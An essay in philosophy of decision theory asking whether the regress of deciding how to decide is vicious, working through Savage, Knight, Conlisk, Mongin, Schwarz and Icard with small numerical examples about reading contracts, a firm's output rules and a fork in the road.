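# Is the regress of deciding how to decide vicious? Computing the optimum and behaving optimally

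## The regress of deciding how to decide, and two ways of meeting a standard

Decision theory studies what an agent, such as a person or a firm, ought to choose given what the agent wants and believes. In most of its models, the agent works out what follows from each option and picks the best without using any time or resources. Real thinking takes time, effort and sometimes money, and whatever a choice uses up in this way is its deliberation cost. Once that cost counts, a rational agent must apparently decide how much to think before choosing. But that decision has a deliberation cost too, so the agent must apparently decide how much to think about how much to think, and so on. This series, in which each decision calls for another about how to make it, is the deliberation regress.

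The regress seems to threaten the idea of thinking the right amount. If a rational agent has to finish the series, nobody with a finite mind is ever rational. If the agent may stop somewhere, we need to explain where, and why not one step earlier or later.

The usual measure of a good choice is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an option as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each unit of money adds one unit of utility, a fair coin toss that pays 16 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 8, so an agent who maximises expected utility will choose a sure 10 instead.

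That definition leaves out the cost of doing the calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised the problem in 1967 with an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Somebody has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from mathematics the bettor already accepts, so the bettor would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The example isolates deliberation cost, because the bettor already has every fact needed and only has to work out the answer. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

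### The boy and the berries

Economists had noticed before Savage that thinking can be more trouble than it is worth. Their stock example was originally about appetite. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall described a boy who picks blackberries to eat. At first the picking is fun and the berries are more than worth the trouble. Then the boy fills up, the work grows tedious, and he stops when the wish to play and the weariness of picking balance the wish to eat. At that point he has got as much satisfaction from picking as he can. An economist would find the same point by drawing two curves and marking where they cross.

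The American economist Frank Knight used the example of the boy in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) and pointed out that the boy draws no curves. So far as he deliberates at all, the boy asks only whether the next few berries are worth the bother, not by how much. Knight added in a footnote that the boy's deliberation does not go very far, and that this is no criticism of him, because "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" wherever deliberating and estimating take more trouble than they are worth. In another note in the same chapter, Knight observed that people eat bread until they are quite full, although the ideal stopping point is probably a little earlier, because finding that point would take more effort than the wasted mouthfuls are worth.

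Taken literally, the remark about rational irrationality contradicts itself, because if being irrational is the rational thing to do, then it isn't irrational. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, hears "an uncomfortable ring of paradox" in it and gives an example that is harder to dismiss than the one about berries. A traveller books a hotel by setting minimum requirements (under $150, within five miles, three stars, breakfast) and taking the first room that meets them. This method is sensible and takes little effort, but it can lead the traveller to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely adequate one for just under $150. The traveller would probably reverse that choice after comparing the two rooms directly.

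Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, suggests a reading of the footnote that removes the contradiction. He thinks Knight uses "rational" for one particular way of choosing, that of Marshall's curve-drawing maximiser, and means that a disposition to choose in some other way brings the best returns in the long run. On this reading, the boy stops picking at about the right time without doing the calculation an economist would use to find that time. Knight was more concerned to reassure economists that such lapses offset each other across a market, which does not show whether any one boy chose well.

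### P, F(P), F(F(P))

The footnote includes the condition that thinking should stop when it takes more effort than it is worth, which raises the question of how anyone can know when that is. John Conlisk (1996) gave the now-standard statement of this difficulty in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey of economic research on agents with limited powers of reasoning.

If a decision problem P assumes that thinking takes no effort, we can correct it by including the effort of solving P. This gives a new problem, F(P), in which the agent must decide how much effort to spend on P. But solving F(P) also takes effort, which F(P) leaves out. Including that effort gives F(F(P)), which takes effort to solve as well, and the series has no apparent end.

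Conlisk also wrote down a simple version of F(P). The agent has a rule of thumb that costs nothing to apply. By spending an amount of effort T, at a price of C per unit, the agent can move from the rule of thumb towards the perfect choice. The movement is partly random, since an agent who could predict exactly where the thinking would lead would know the answer already. In P, the agent looks for the action with the highest payoff. In F(P), the agent looks for the T that makes the following as large as possible:

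(expected payoff of the action chosen after effort T) − C × T

If C is very large, the best T is zero and the agent uses the rule of thumb. If C is zero, the agent thinks without limit and arrives at the perfect choice. For values in between, the agent should keep thinking until the expected gain from one more unit of thought equals C. William Baumol and Richard Quandt described this condition in 1964 and called a decision that satisfies it "optimally imperfect".

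That answer would work if the agent could find the best T without effort. But Conlisk asked why somebody who cannot solve P would be able to solve F(P), which will often be more complicated. Miles Kimball claims in *Cognitive Economics* that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than the decision itself. He may think so because solving F(P) requires some idea of how good the agent's answer to P would be after a minute's thought, and after an hour's, which is hard to estimate without knowing a good deal about P. Thorstad illustrates the same series with a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. That person can choose a sum, a way of choosing a sum, or a way of choosing among those ways. After a few rounds, the problem has little in common with the original question of how much to save.

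Conlisk recommended that economic modellers work with P and F(P) and neglect the rest, at least at first, because the later problems seem "overly convoluted". This is reasonable advice on modelling, and he noted that economists were already doing it. Weatherson objects that it does not remove the regress. A problem that is convoluted to state can still make a serious difference when somebody tries to solve it. And if the higher problems are harder than P, it seems arbitrary to pick one and suppose that a rational agent solves it.

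The regress has had little attention, although it seems to threaten so much. In 1954 Savage suspected that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", but he did not pursue the point. The economist Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". Conlisk could find only three papers that discussed the matter in any detail. Weatherson reports that little changed afterwards except the conclusion writers drew. Before the mid-1990s they tended to cite the regress as a reason to leave deliberation costs out of the theory. Later writers have tended to accept that the costs are real and to cite the regress as a reason to give up on optimising models and observe how people in fact cope. Writers have used the argument to support these two very different conclusions in only a sentence or two, so it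 probably needs a closer look.

### Two offers

"Solving" F(P) might mean working out the answer or doing what it recommends. An example with small numbers shows the difference.

An agent must choose between offer A, which is worth 10, and offer B, a contract the agent already holds. The contract is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0, and the agent has to work through its terms to find out which. As with the digit of pi, the agent has all the information it needs but hasn't yet worked out the answer. Half of such contracts are short and half are long. Reading a short one reduces the agent's payoff by 1, and reading a long one reduces it by 4. The agent can tell at a glance which kind it has.

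If reading didn't reduce utility, the agent would read every contract, take B whenever it turned out to be worth 16 and take A otherwise, for an average of 13. That is the answer to P. An agent who doesn't read takes A and gets 10, because an unread contract has an expected utility of 8. Once the utility lost by reading is subtracted, reading a short contract nets 13 − 1 = 12, which is better than 10, and reading a long one nets 13 − 4 = 9, which is worse.

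A deliberation policy is a rule that determines when and how much an agent thinks before acting, and an agent can follow one without knowing it. One such policy is never reading, which averages 10. Always reading averages 10.5, halfway between 12 for short contracts and 9 for long ones. Reading only the short contracts averages 11, halfway between 12 and the 10 that the agent gets by taking A whenever a contract is long. No other rule based on length has a higher average.

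Suppose an agent has no such rule and calculates for each contract whether to read it. The calculation is always correct but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3. This agent reads the short contracts, skips the long ones, and averages 11 − 0.3 = 10.7.

| What the agent does | Short contract | Long contract | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always reads | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Reads only the short ones | 12 | 10 | 11 |
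| Calculates each time whether to read | 11.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 |

Calculating is not a foolish thing to do here. It beats reading everything and it beats reading nothing, although the margin depends on the price: at 0.5 per calculation the agent would do no better than by always reading, and at 1 no better than by never reading. If Kimball is right about how hard such questions are, 0.3 is a generous figure. (Whether to spend the 0.3 is of course a further question, the one that F(F(P)) poses, and one could extend the example upwards through as many levels as one liked.)

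An agent who reads the short contracts out of habit ends up 0.3 ahead of the calculating agent every time, even though both read the same contracts and accept the same offers.

The calculating agent computes the optimum, meaning that it works out which deliberation policy is best and adopts it for that reason. The habitual agent matches the optimum, meaning that it behaves as the best deliberation policy prescribes, whether or not anyone has worked out that it is best. Strictly speaking, the calculating agent does not match the optimum, because it does some calculation and the best policy in the table includes none.

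One reason to think the habitual agent is rational is that it collects more than any other agent in the table. But if asked why it left a long contract unread, it may have no answer beyond "I never read the long ones", and many people who say that sort of thing are being lazy. Weatherson holds that doing what the best policy prescribes is enough to be rational, but not everyone agrees.

The question is awkward partly because the habit has to come from somewhere, and the table doesn't show where. The agent may have worked it out once. Kimball, in a passage that Weatherson quotes, imagines a shopper who spends one afternoon considering how much time to give to comparing prices, and then applies the result on every later trip. An agent who lost the 0.3 once and remembered the answer would lose only 0.003 per contract over a hundred contracts. But that agent still computed the optimum once, and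 could have wondered beforehand how long to spend computing it. Alternatively, a teacher or a designer may have done the computing and given the agent the rule.

Experience might also lead an agent to the best policy without anyone computing it. Conlisk called the conditions for this "delicate". The agent has to meet a long run of problems on which thinking stays costly, the best amount of thinking has to stay the same from one problem to the next, and the agent has to find its way to that amount. A small change can break the second condition. Suppose the cost of reading a long contract falls from 4 to 2. Reading one now nets 11, so the best policy is to read everything, for an average of 11.5. The habitual agent keeps skipping the long contracts and still gets 11. The calculating agent notices the change, reads everything, and gets 11.2 after subtracting the 0.3 cost of calculating.

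A person may also have the habit by luck. Someone who skips long contracts because they find long documents boring will average exactly 11 while the original costs hold, the same as an employee whose firm tested the rule on thousands of cases before issuing it. Nobody could tell the two apart from their payoffs alone, so if they differ in rationality, the difference lies in how each acquired the habit or how each could justify it.

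## What would make the regress vicious

In the example of the two offers, the regress seems to be a problem for the agent who calculates but not for the agent with the habit. Writing the argument out in numbered steps helps to check that impression.

1. People sometimes decide rationally.
2. Whoever decides does so in some way, such as calculating, following a rule of thumb or taking the first acceptable option.
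3. An agent decides rationally only if the agent has already decided, rationally, which way of deciding to use.
4. Deciding which way to use is a further decision, separate from the one that follows it.
5. So anyone who decides rationally has already made infinitely many rational decisions.
6. Nobody makes infinitely many decisions before acting.
7. So nobody ever decides rationally, which contradicts premise 1.

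Premise 3 is the one to examine, since without it there is no series. Deliberation cost is what makes it attractive. Once thinking uses something up, some ways of deciding are wasteful, and it seems careless to adopt one without considering whether it is among them. But somebody could agree that ways of deciding are better or worse and accept only a weaker premise:

3*. An agent decides rationally only if its way of deciding is the best available, whether or not anyone has decided to use it.

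Premise 3 requires the agent to compute the optimum at every level, while 3* requires only that the agent's behavior match it. If we replace 3 with 3*, step 5 no longer follows, because an agent who reads only the short contracts can satisfy 3* without having made any earlier decision.

That may look too easy, and an infinite series could still return in some other form. It also matters what the argument establishes against premise 3. Wieland (2010), in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, separates two patterns of regress argument using Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians. The first pattern assumes that every unreliable person has a guard and that every guard is unreliable. It follows that there are infinitely many guards, but the world has only a finite number (Wieland supposes 19), so one of the assumptions is false. In the second pattern, somebody hires a guard to solve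 the problem of an unreliable person, but the guard is no use until somebody guards the guard, so hiring guards never solves the problem.

The numbered argument follows the pattern with the 19 guards, and it does not settle which premise to reject. A pessimist could keep premise 3 and reject premise 1. The other pattern gives the narrower result that nobody can reach a rational decision by first deciding how to decide, if each such decision needs another before it. An agent might still reach a rational decision in a different way, and the habitual agent may do so.

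### No first step

A regress is vicious if it gives a reason to reject the view that generates it. Being infinite is not enough, since every whole number has a successor and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out, few people have found this worrying. *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (Nolan 2001) argues that regresses can be vicious for several kinds of reasons, so the deliberation regress needs testing against each.

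A regress is sometimes a symptom of a contradiction in the theory. The encyclopedia's example is a version of Plato's theory of Forms, in which three principles generate an endless series of Forms but are also inconsistent with each other, so we could reject the theory without noticing the series. Premise 3 involves no such contradiction, because a being with an endless past could satisfy it by having made each decision after an earlier one. The premise conflicts only with our beliefs that people sometimes decide rationally and that they don't make infinitely many decisions first.

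That is a milder fault, and it may discredit very little. Nolan's *Infinite Barbarians* gives an example. Historians explain some of the Sarmatians' incursions across the Danube into the Roman Empire by pressure from the Goths, and some of the Goths' movements by pressure from the Huns. Perhaps another people was pressing on the Huns. Nobody would continue the series forever, because the steppe and its population were finite. But although an infinite series of tribes is absurd, that is no objection to the explanation of why the Sarmatians moved.

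Deciding how to decide is similar. Calculating whether to read each contract beats always reading, so the first step up the series is worth taking for an agent without the habit. The numbered argument is a reason to reject an obligation to think about how to think every time, but not a reason to stop thinking about it.

Premise 6 could also use some support. Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, asks how anyone would count the intentions around them, and the same question applies to decisions. If we are sure that there are finitely many decisions, the reason is probably that a finite being can't perform infinitely many tasks in a finite time. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, doubts even this, since each stage might take less time than the last. If choosing takes a minute, deciding how to choose takes half a minute, deciding how to decide that takes a quarter of a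 minute, and so on, the whole series takes two minutes.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help a human being much. The seventeenth decision would last less than a thousandth of a second, about the length of a single nerve impulse, and infinitely many shorter ones would remain. The order is also wrong, because Premise 3 places each decision about method before the decision it governs, so the shortest decisions come earliest and none comes first. The agent has decided nothing at the start of the two minutes, yet has made infinitely many decisions after any interval, however short.

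Someone counting up through the whole numbers never finishes but can start at one. Under premise 3, the agent has no first step, because it would have to finish an endless task before making any given decision. More time or a quicker mind would not provide one. In practice, this is the most serious objection to an agent who must compute at every level, because it does not depend on how much time or effort the thinking takes.

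Maurin thinks the direction of dependence is the only interesting difference between vicious regresses and harmless ones. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on. This regress bothers hardly anyone, because the later truths follow from the first, and the first does not depend on them. Maurin counts a regress as vicious when the first item depends on the second, the second on the third, and so on.

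Premise 3 produces a vicious series. The weaker 3* also produces a series, but the dependence runs the other way. Given the payoffs and costs of the two offers, the agent does best by reading only the short contracts and not calculating whether to, not calculating whether to calculate, and not calculating whether to do that. All these truths follow from the same payoffs and costs. The agent need not know any of them before deciding about the contract, just as snow's being white does not depend on the truths about truth.

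### Borrowed sugar

Premise 3 might also fail as an explanation of what makes a decision rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares explanations of this kind to borrowing. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna. If Breanna has to borrow it from Craig, Craig ends up a bag short. In any finite chain, the last lender ends up a bag short. But if the chain never ends, everyone borrows a bag and passes it on, so nobody is short, and Anne has sugar that came from nowhere.

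Suppose a choice of retirement savings owes its rationality to the rational choice of a method, which owes its own to the rational choice of a way of choosing methods. Then rationality is like the sugar, and we never learn where it comes from. (Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 to the idea that intelligent action always gets its intelligence from earlier planning on much the same ground.)

A defender of premise 3 can answer that every decision in the series has an explanation, because the one before it makes it rational. The encyclopedia reports that the philosophers Ricki Bliss and Graham Priest give a similar answer about other regresses, but both admit that something remains unexplained. Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which is active if its predecessor is active and passive otherwise. The objects could all be active or all be passive, and nothing in the arrangement determines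 which.

The same would be true of decisions if each were rational exactly when its predecessor was. One agent could have an endless history of rational decisions about method and another an endless history of irrational ones, and nothing in the series would distinguish the two. Whether this is a serious fault depends on what we want explained. It isn't one if we only want to know why this decision was rational, given that the last one was. But we asked what it takes to think the right amount, and assuming that someone already did so one level up does little to answer that.

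When an agent only has to match the optimum, the explanation of why its policy is best does not rely on any earlier rational decision. The encyclopedia describes Bob Hale's distinction between explanations that work only if the thing doing the explaining has the feature being explained and explanations that work whether or not it does. Reading only the short contracts is the best policy because it has the highest average payoff. That explanation is of the second kind and refers only to payoffs, so it is complete after one step.

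It doesn't explain how the agent acquired the habit, but a habit can form without any rational decisions, so asking how it formed doesn't restart the regress.

### Paying for every level

An agent might try to avoid the problem of the missing first step by reversing the order. It could begin with the contract, then consider whether to read it, then consider whether that question is worth considering, and so on. This series has a first step but no last one, and each step uses some of the agent's resources.

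Suppose that each further level of calculation in the two-offer example costs 0.3, as the first does. Suppose also that every calculation is correct and that the agent still reads the short contracts and skips the long ones. With k levels, the average payoff is then 11 − 0.3k.

| Levels of calculation | Total cost | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (the habit) | 0 | 11 |
| One | 0.3 | 10.7 |
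| Two | 0.6 | 10.4 |
| Three | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Four | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Endless, each at half the price of the one before | 0.6 | 10.4 |

One level of calculation beats always reading, which averages 10.5, but two levels do not. At the second level, the agent correctly works out that calculating is better than always reading by 0.2, but working this out reduces its payoff by 0.3. After a fourth level, it would have done better to take the sure 10 every time without reading. If each further level reduces the payoff by the same amount, the losses grow without limit.

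The last row of the table shows that an endless series of calculations can reduce the agent's payoff by only a finite amount. If the deduction halves at each level, the total is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 and so on, which adds up to 0.6. If the agent could also fit all this thinking into a finite time, it could complete the series and collect 10.4 on average. But it would do better by always reading, without calculating at all.

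The result depends on the numbers. If the first level lowers the average by 0.2 and each further level again lowers it by half as much as the one before, the total reduction is 0.4 and the average is 10.6. An agent who thought through infinitely many levels would then beat one who read everything, but would still do worse than an agent who stopped after one level (10.8), and worse still than the agent with the habit. If the first level lowers the average by 0.3, the reduction would have to shrink by more than 60 per cent from each level to the next for the endless series to beat reading everything.

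So whether the regress demands too much effort depends on how fast the effort falls from one level to the next. In practice it probably rises. Thorstad takes the effort of solving each problem in the hierarchy to increase rapidly with its level while the benefits soon diminish, and Kimball similarly claims that deciding how long to think is harder than the original decision. If they are right, an agent who must compute at every level would need unlimited effort and would also have nowhere to start.

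The habitual agent puts no effort into the levels above the habit. Acquiring the habit may have taken some effort, but that effort does not grow with the number of levels at which the habit turns out to be best.

Extravagance is a different sort of objection, because it concerns the entities a theory commits us to rather than the resources an agent must use. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts an example Nolan emphasized, the old story that the Earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. The story isn't contradictory, and for all we know there is room in space for the turtles. But Nolan thinks that two turtles are worse than one, seven million are much worse than two, and infinitely many are the limit of this series of absurdities. For Nolan, a regress whose only fault is extravagance is harmless when the theory is good enough to justify the extra entities.

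By this standard, premise 3 is a poor description of what people do. It implies that Marshall's boy makes infinitely many decisions before each handful of blackberries, and we can explain his picking without them. Premise 3* implies only that there are infinitely many truths about what would be best, which seem no more extravagant than the truths about whole numbers.

This is the weakest of the charges, though. According to the encyclopedia, David Lewis saw no reason to prefer a theory merely because it has fewer things of the same kind, and extra decisions are all of one kind. Maurin objects that parsimony can't separate vicious regresses from harmless ones, since both contain infinitely many items. She thinks it can still make one theory better than another, which is enough here to prefer the theory that doesn't attribute extra decisions to the boy with the berries.

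### Mongin's firm

So far, the agent's upper levels of calculation have always confirmed what the lower ones recommended, but they might instead overturn it. Then we would not know what the agent ought to do, even if it could think through all the levels. This could also be a problem for the habitual agent, because it would be unclear what its behavior should match.

Mongin built a test for viciousness on this possibility. He first denies that an endless series by itself refutes a theory. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Nobody rejects this assumption as absurd, and it can be stated without mentioning infinity. Mongin suggests treating a regress of decisions as a sequence and asking whether it converges. On the most natural version of the test, the regress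 is harmless if the recommendation stops changing after some level. He also mentions a looser version, on which the recommendations need only approach a limit, but he finds it less plausible.

His illustration is a firm that has to choose how much to produce. Labour is its only input, so the best output depends on the wage. At the first level, the firm looks for a rule that assigns to each wage the output with the highest profit. But finding the best output is work, and the firm employs programmers to do it, at the same wage as everyone else. The first level leaves their pay out. At the second level, the firm looks for the rule that makes the following as large as possible, given the current wage:

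(profit from the output that the rule prescribes at this wage) − (cost of the rule at this wage)

The firm also pays programmers to choose a rule in this way, but it counts that pay only at the third level. As in the series that begins with P and F(P), no level includes the cost of its own calculation.

Mongin then assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it prescribes. A rule that prescribes the same decision at every wage, which he calls constant, therefore costs the least. He derives from this that unless the first optimal rule is constant, the regress does not converge at any wage.

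Some invented figures illustrate the proof. The wage is either 1 or 2. When it is 1, the best output is 100 units, for a profit of 50 before the programmers' pay. When it is 2, the best output is 60 units, for a profit of 20. A rule with two different outputs takes two hours of programming, and a constant rule takes one.

The first optimal rule is "make 100 when the wage is low and 60 when it is high". When the wage is low, the firm makes 100 units under this rule and keeps 50 − 2 = 48. Under the rule "always make 100", it makes the same 100 units but keeps 50 − 1 = 49, so this constant rule replaces the original one at the second level. When the wage is high, the firm keeps 20 − 4 = 16 under the original rule and 20 − 2 = 18 under "always make 60", so a different constant rule replaces the original.

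The second level's rule is therefore to adopt "always make 100" when the wage is low and "always make 60" when it is high. This rule also varies with the wage. At the third level, if the wage is low, the firm can save money by replacing it with "adopt 'always make 100' whatever the wage". If the wage is high, the firm would choose a different replacement. So the third level's rule varies with the wage too, the fourth level replaces it, and the replacements never end.

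If the best output had been 100 at both wages, no rule could have cost less than the first one, so no later level would have had a reason to replace it. This is the exception in Mongin's result. The proof also requires all constant rules to cost the same, which his "ceteris paribus" presumably covers. If "always make 100" cost far more than "always make 60", the second level might choose 60 at both wages, and the series could then settle down.

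At every level the firm makes 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high, but the rule by which it arrives at that output never settles. Mongin describes the replacement as the constant rule whose value is whatever the first optimal rule prescribes at the current wage, so the output at the second level is the same by construction. The third level selects a rule that selects that rule, which again gives the same output.

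Whether the regress is vicious by Mongin's test therefore depends on what has to stop changing. In his proof it is the rule. Thorstad, in a note, takes the result to mean that a solution exists only for a procedure that returns the same act in every state of the world, and remarks that such procedures are typically irrational because they are insensitive to evidence. In his main text, Thorstad describes convergence differently, as a matter of the rational options at every level beyond some point leading to one and the same act. By that standard the firm's regress converges immediately, and the firm's output remains sensitive to the wage. (Other economists, whom Thorstad also discusses, look for a limit of the whole hierarchy of problems instead.)

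The proof is a problem for a firm that must compute the optimum, because whatever rule the firm adopts, it has a reason at the next level to adopt another. But a firm that already makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high one has no reason at any level to make a different amount.

The regress can change what an agent does. Mongin stresses that the second level need not recommend the same act as the first, and the two offers show how they can differ. Suppose a long contract happens to be worth 16. In P, where thinking is free, the agent reads it and accepts B. In F(P), reading a long contract isn't worth the cost, so the agent skips it and accepts A. If calculating costs 0.6 instead of 0.3, an agent without the habit gets 10.4 by calculating each time and 10.5 by always reading. F(F(P)) therefore recommends always reading, and the agent accepts B again.

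These reversals come from the cost of finding the best policy. An agent who already reads only the short contracts still averages 11, whatever calculating would have cost. For an agent to match the optimum, some policy must be best after subtracting the costs its followers actually incur, but the recommendations for agents who lack that policy need not agree from one level to the next.

Mongin's assumption about costs does not undermine the habit. Under that assumption, "read only the short ones" should cost more to follow than "always read" or "never read", because it prescribes two different acts. For a short contract, "always read" prescribes the same act at lower cost, and for a long one "never read" does. But an agent can benefit from this only by switching rules after checking which kind of contract it has, and the original rule already required that check. Likewise, in the firm, "always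 make 100" is the lower-cost choice only for somebody who already knows that the wage is low.

A deliberation policy has to serve for a whole run of contracts. Over such a run, leaving aside the cost of following the rules, "read only the short ones" beats the better of the two constant rules by 0.5 per contract. It therefore remains the best policy as long as telling short contracts from long ones adds less than 0.5 per contract to the cost. Mongin replaces rules one wage at a time, which does not show that a constant rule would be better as a standing policy.

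Mongin claims only a limited scope for his result. In his model, one wage affects the costs at every level, as it would if the same programmers did all the work or if the pay of each level's specialists rose and fell together. Without that link, he says, the regress would "completely change in character". He also calls the result an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and it bears on only some applications of optimisation.

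He also describes a firm that avoids the endless replacement. It optimises up to some chosen level and keeps its existing rule at every level above that. Its recommendations stop changing, so its regress is harmless by his test. Mongin does not count this as optimising, because an optimiser would work out the best rule afresh at each level, and he warns that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. A firm that stopped at a bad rule would keep it for ever and still pass the test.

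## The argument that calculating is never the best option

Mongin's firm pays programmers at every level, and so far nobody has questioned whether it should pay for any calculation at all. Decision theory requires an agent to choose an option with the highest expected utility, but not to calculate expected utilities first. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2017) argued that if calculating them uses up anything of value, the theory seems to imply that nobody should ever do it.

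### Left, Right or Calculate

An agent at a fork in the road can go Left, go Right or Calculate. Calculating means working out the expected utilities of Left and Right, then taking the road with the higher one, or Left if they tie. The outcome of each road depends on whether the world is Bright or Dark, which the agent does not know.

Suppose the agent gives Bright a probability of 0.6. Left is worth 20 if the world is Bright and 0 if it is Dark, while Right is worth 5 and 15. Then:

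EU(Left) = 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12

EU(Right) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9

Calculate eventually puts the agent on one of these two roads. Schwarz assumes that the outcome is the same as if the agent had taken that road directly, except that the effort of calculating makes it somewhat worse, say always by 1.

He also assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world. This seems right, because the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities, which are the same whether the world is Bright or Dark. If the calculation sends the agent Left, the probability of Bright is still 0.6 and Left is still worth 12. So if q is the agent's probability that the calculation will favour Left:

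EU(Calculate) = q × EU(Left) + (1 − q) × EU(Right) − cost

With q at 0.7, this comes to 8.4 + 2.7 − 1 = 10.1. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two numbers, so Calculate is worth at most 11 whatever q is, while going Left is worth 12. Whatever the payoffs, the agent does better by directly taking the road with the higher expected utility than by calculating.

The argument depends mainly on the independence assumption. Suppose the agent could look at the sky, for the same cost of 1, and learn whether the world is Bright. It would then go Left in a Bright world and Right in a Dark one, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 − 1 = 17. Looking is worth so much because what the agent learns is correlated with the roads' payoffs.

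### Choosing a way of choosing

Schwarz himself considers one response, that the list of options mixes two kinds of thing. Left and Right are act options, which are things the agent might do. Calculate is a process option, a way of arriving at an act, like trusting one's instincts or picking the road with the best worst case. Perhaps nobody can go Left without arriving at that act by some process, in which case we should compare Calculate only with other processes.

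On that comparison, calculating is sometimes best. If the agent's instincts pick the better road 60 per cent of the time, trusting them is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.8, and calculating is worth 11. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, trusting them is worth 11.1, so it is better than calculating.

If the agent must choose a process for choosing processes before it can choose a process, we are back with premise 3 of the regress argument. If it can adopt a process without doing that, the regress stops there, and Schwarz sees no reason why it couldn't have stopped one level earlier, with the agent simply going Left. Somebody at a real fork seems able to go left, go right, or sit down and do sums. There will be some psychological explanation, such as habit, for whichever they do, but that is as true of doing sums as of going left. Schwarz is not convinced by this response, although he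 allows that somebody might rescue it.

A rescue could replace premise 3 with the weaker 3* and compare instinct with calculation by how well each does, whether or not the agent chose between them. But this compares an instinctive agent with a calculating one. For a single agent at the fork who can take either Left or Right, Left is still worth more than Calculate.

### An agent with nothing to work out

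Schwarz's other response concerns the value of q. If the agent is certain of its own probabilities and utilities, the laws of probability require it to be certain of everything that follows from them. They imply that Left is worth 12 and Right 9, so the agent should already be certain that the calculation would favour Left. The correct value of q was therefore 1 from the start, and the agent had no need to calculate before taking the road it already knew to be better.

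An ideal Bayesian agent, whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability perfectly, is logically omniscient, which means it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. According to Schwarz, such agents "never calculate anything, because they already know the result", though people often picture them constantly working out expected utilities. His argument therefore holds for ideal agents, but only because they have nothing to find out by thinking.

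Someone who wonders whether to calculate does not yet know the result. Schwarz sees two ways to describe such a person, each with a problem. If they are unsure of their own probabilities and utilities, it is unclear what they would calculate with. If their degrees of belief break the laws of probability, it is unclear that maximising expected utility is the right standard for them. He concludes that we need a good model of limited agents before we can say when they should calculate.

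His result does not apply to the example of the two offers because the agent there is limited in this way. It has the contract and is unsure only of what follows from the terms. If the result of reading were independent of the contract's value, the agent would accept B half the time, when it is worth 8 on average, and A the other half, for an average of 9, or 8 after subtracting the cost of reading a short contract. In fact the agent gets 12 after that cost, because it accepts B only when B is worth 16. Reading is a sort of calculation, but its result varies with what is at stake, as the result of looking at the sky does. An ideal agent could never be in this position, since it would know the contract's value as soon as it had the terms.

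Schwarz's result does hold one level up, where the agent calculates whether to read. For any contract, calculating first nets 0.3 less than immediately taking the better option, so it is never best. But an agent who doesn't know which contracts are worth reading can't act on that fact, and still does better by calculating than by reading every contract or none.

His worry about the standard has less force here too. The averages in this example are what each agent would collect over a long run of contracts, so we can compare them without assuming that anyone's beliefs obey the laws of probability.

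### Savage's bettor and Hacking's scientist

Savage's bettor, who must stake money on a remote digit of pi, is in the same position as the reader of the contract. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two challenges in the example. One is to describe the state of mind of somebody who doesn't know the digit but knows everything it follows from. The other is to compare ways of deliberating when thinking uses resources. Icard considers the second more pressing and thinks we can meet it without solving the first.

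Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same 1967 journal issue. He described a scientist whose probability model is too complicated to solve exactly in a reasonable time. The scientist instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the answer from many random trials. An exact answer would be better, but not if it takes a week longer. Before starting, the scientist may also decide how to decide, by spending ten minutes with a pencil working out which method to use.

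Hacking saw no paradox in this. He wrote that we can count the cost of thinking at as many levels as we like, as long as we ignore the cost of the last one. Ten minutes of work with a pencil is little compared with hours of computing, and practical cost estimates are rounded to one or two per cent anyway.

Icard agrees about the scientist but objects that the last cost may not always be small enough to ignore. The example of the two offers supports him, because a second level of calculation there costs less than 3 per cent of what the agent collects but still makes calculating worse than reading everything. The cost can be ignored only if it is small compared with the difference between the options, and finding that difference may take some work.

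Icard also formalises the scientist's problem. The scientist must report whether the roads will be icy, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they will be. A correct report of ice scores 15 and a false one −20. A correct report of no ice scores 10 and a false one −25. Running a simulation subtracts 2.5 from the score, and the simulation is right three times in four. An exact calculation also subtracts 2.5 and is right nine times in ten, but it has a 60 per cent chance of producing no answer. The scientist can give up 1 point to find out beforehand whether the calculation will produce one.

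If the simulation points to ice, reporting ice is worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. If it points to no ice, reporting no ice is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 3.75, or 1.25 after subtracting the cost of 2.5. The same method gives the values of the other plans.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Report ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
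| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Check first, then use the exact method if it will work and the simulation if not | 2.35 |

(Icard's own figure for the simulation is lower because of a slip in the arithmetic, which also affects the last row. Checking first is the best plan either way.)

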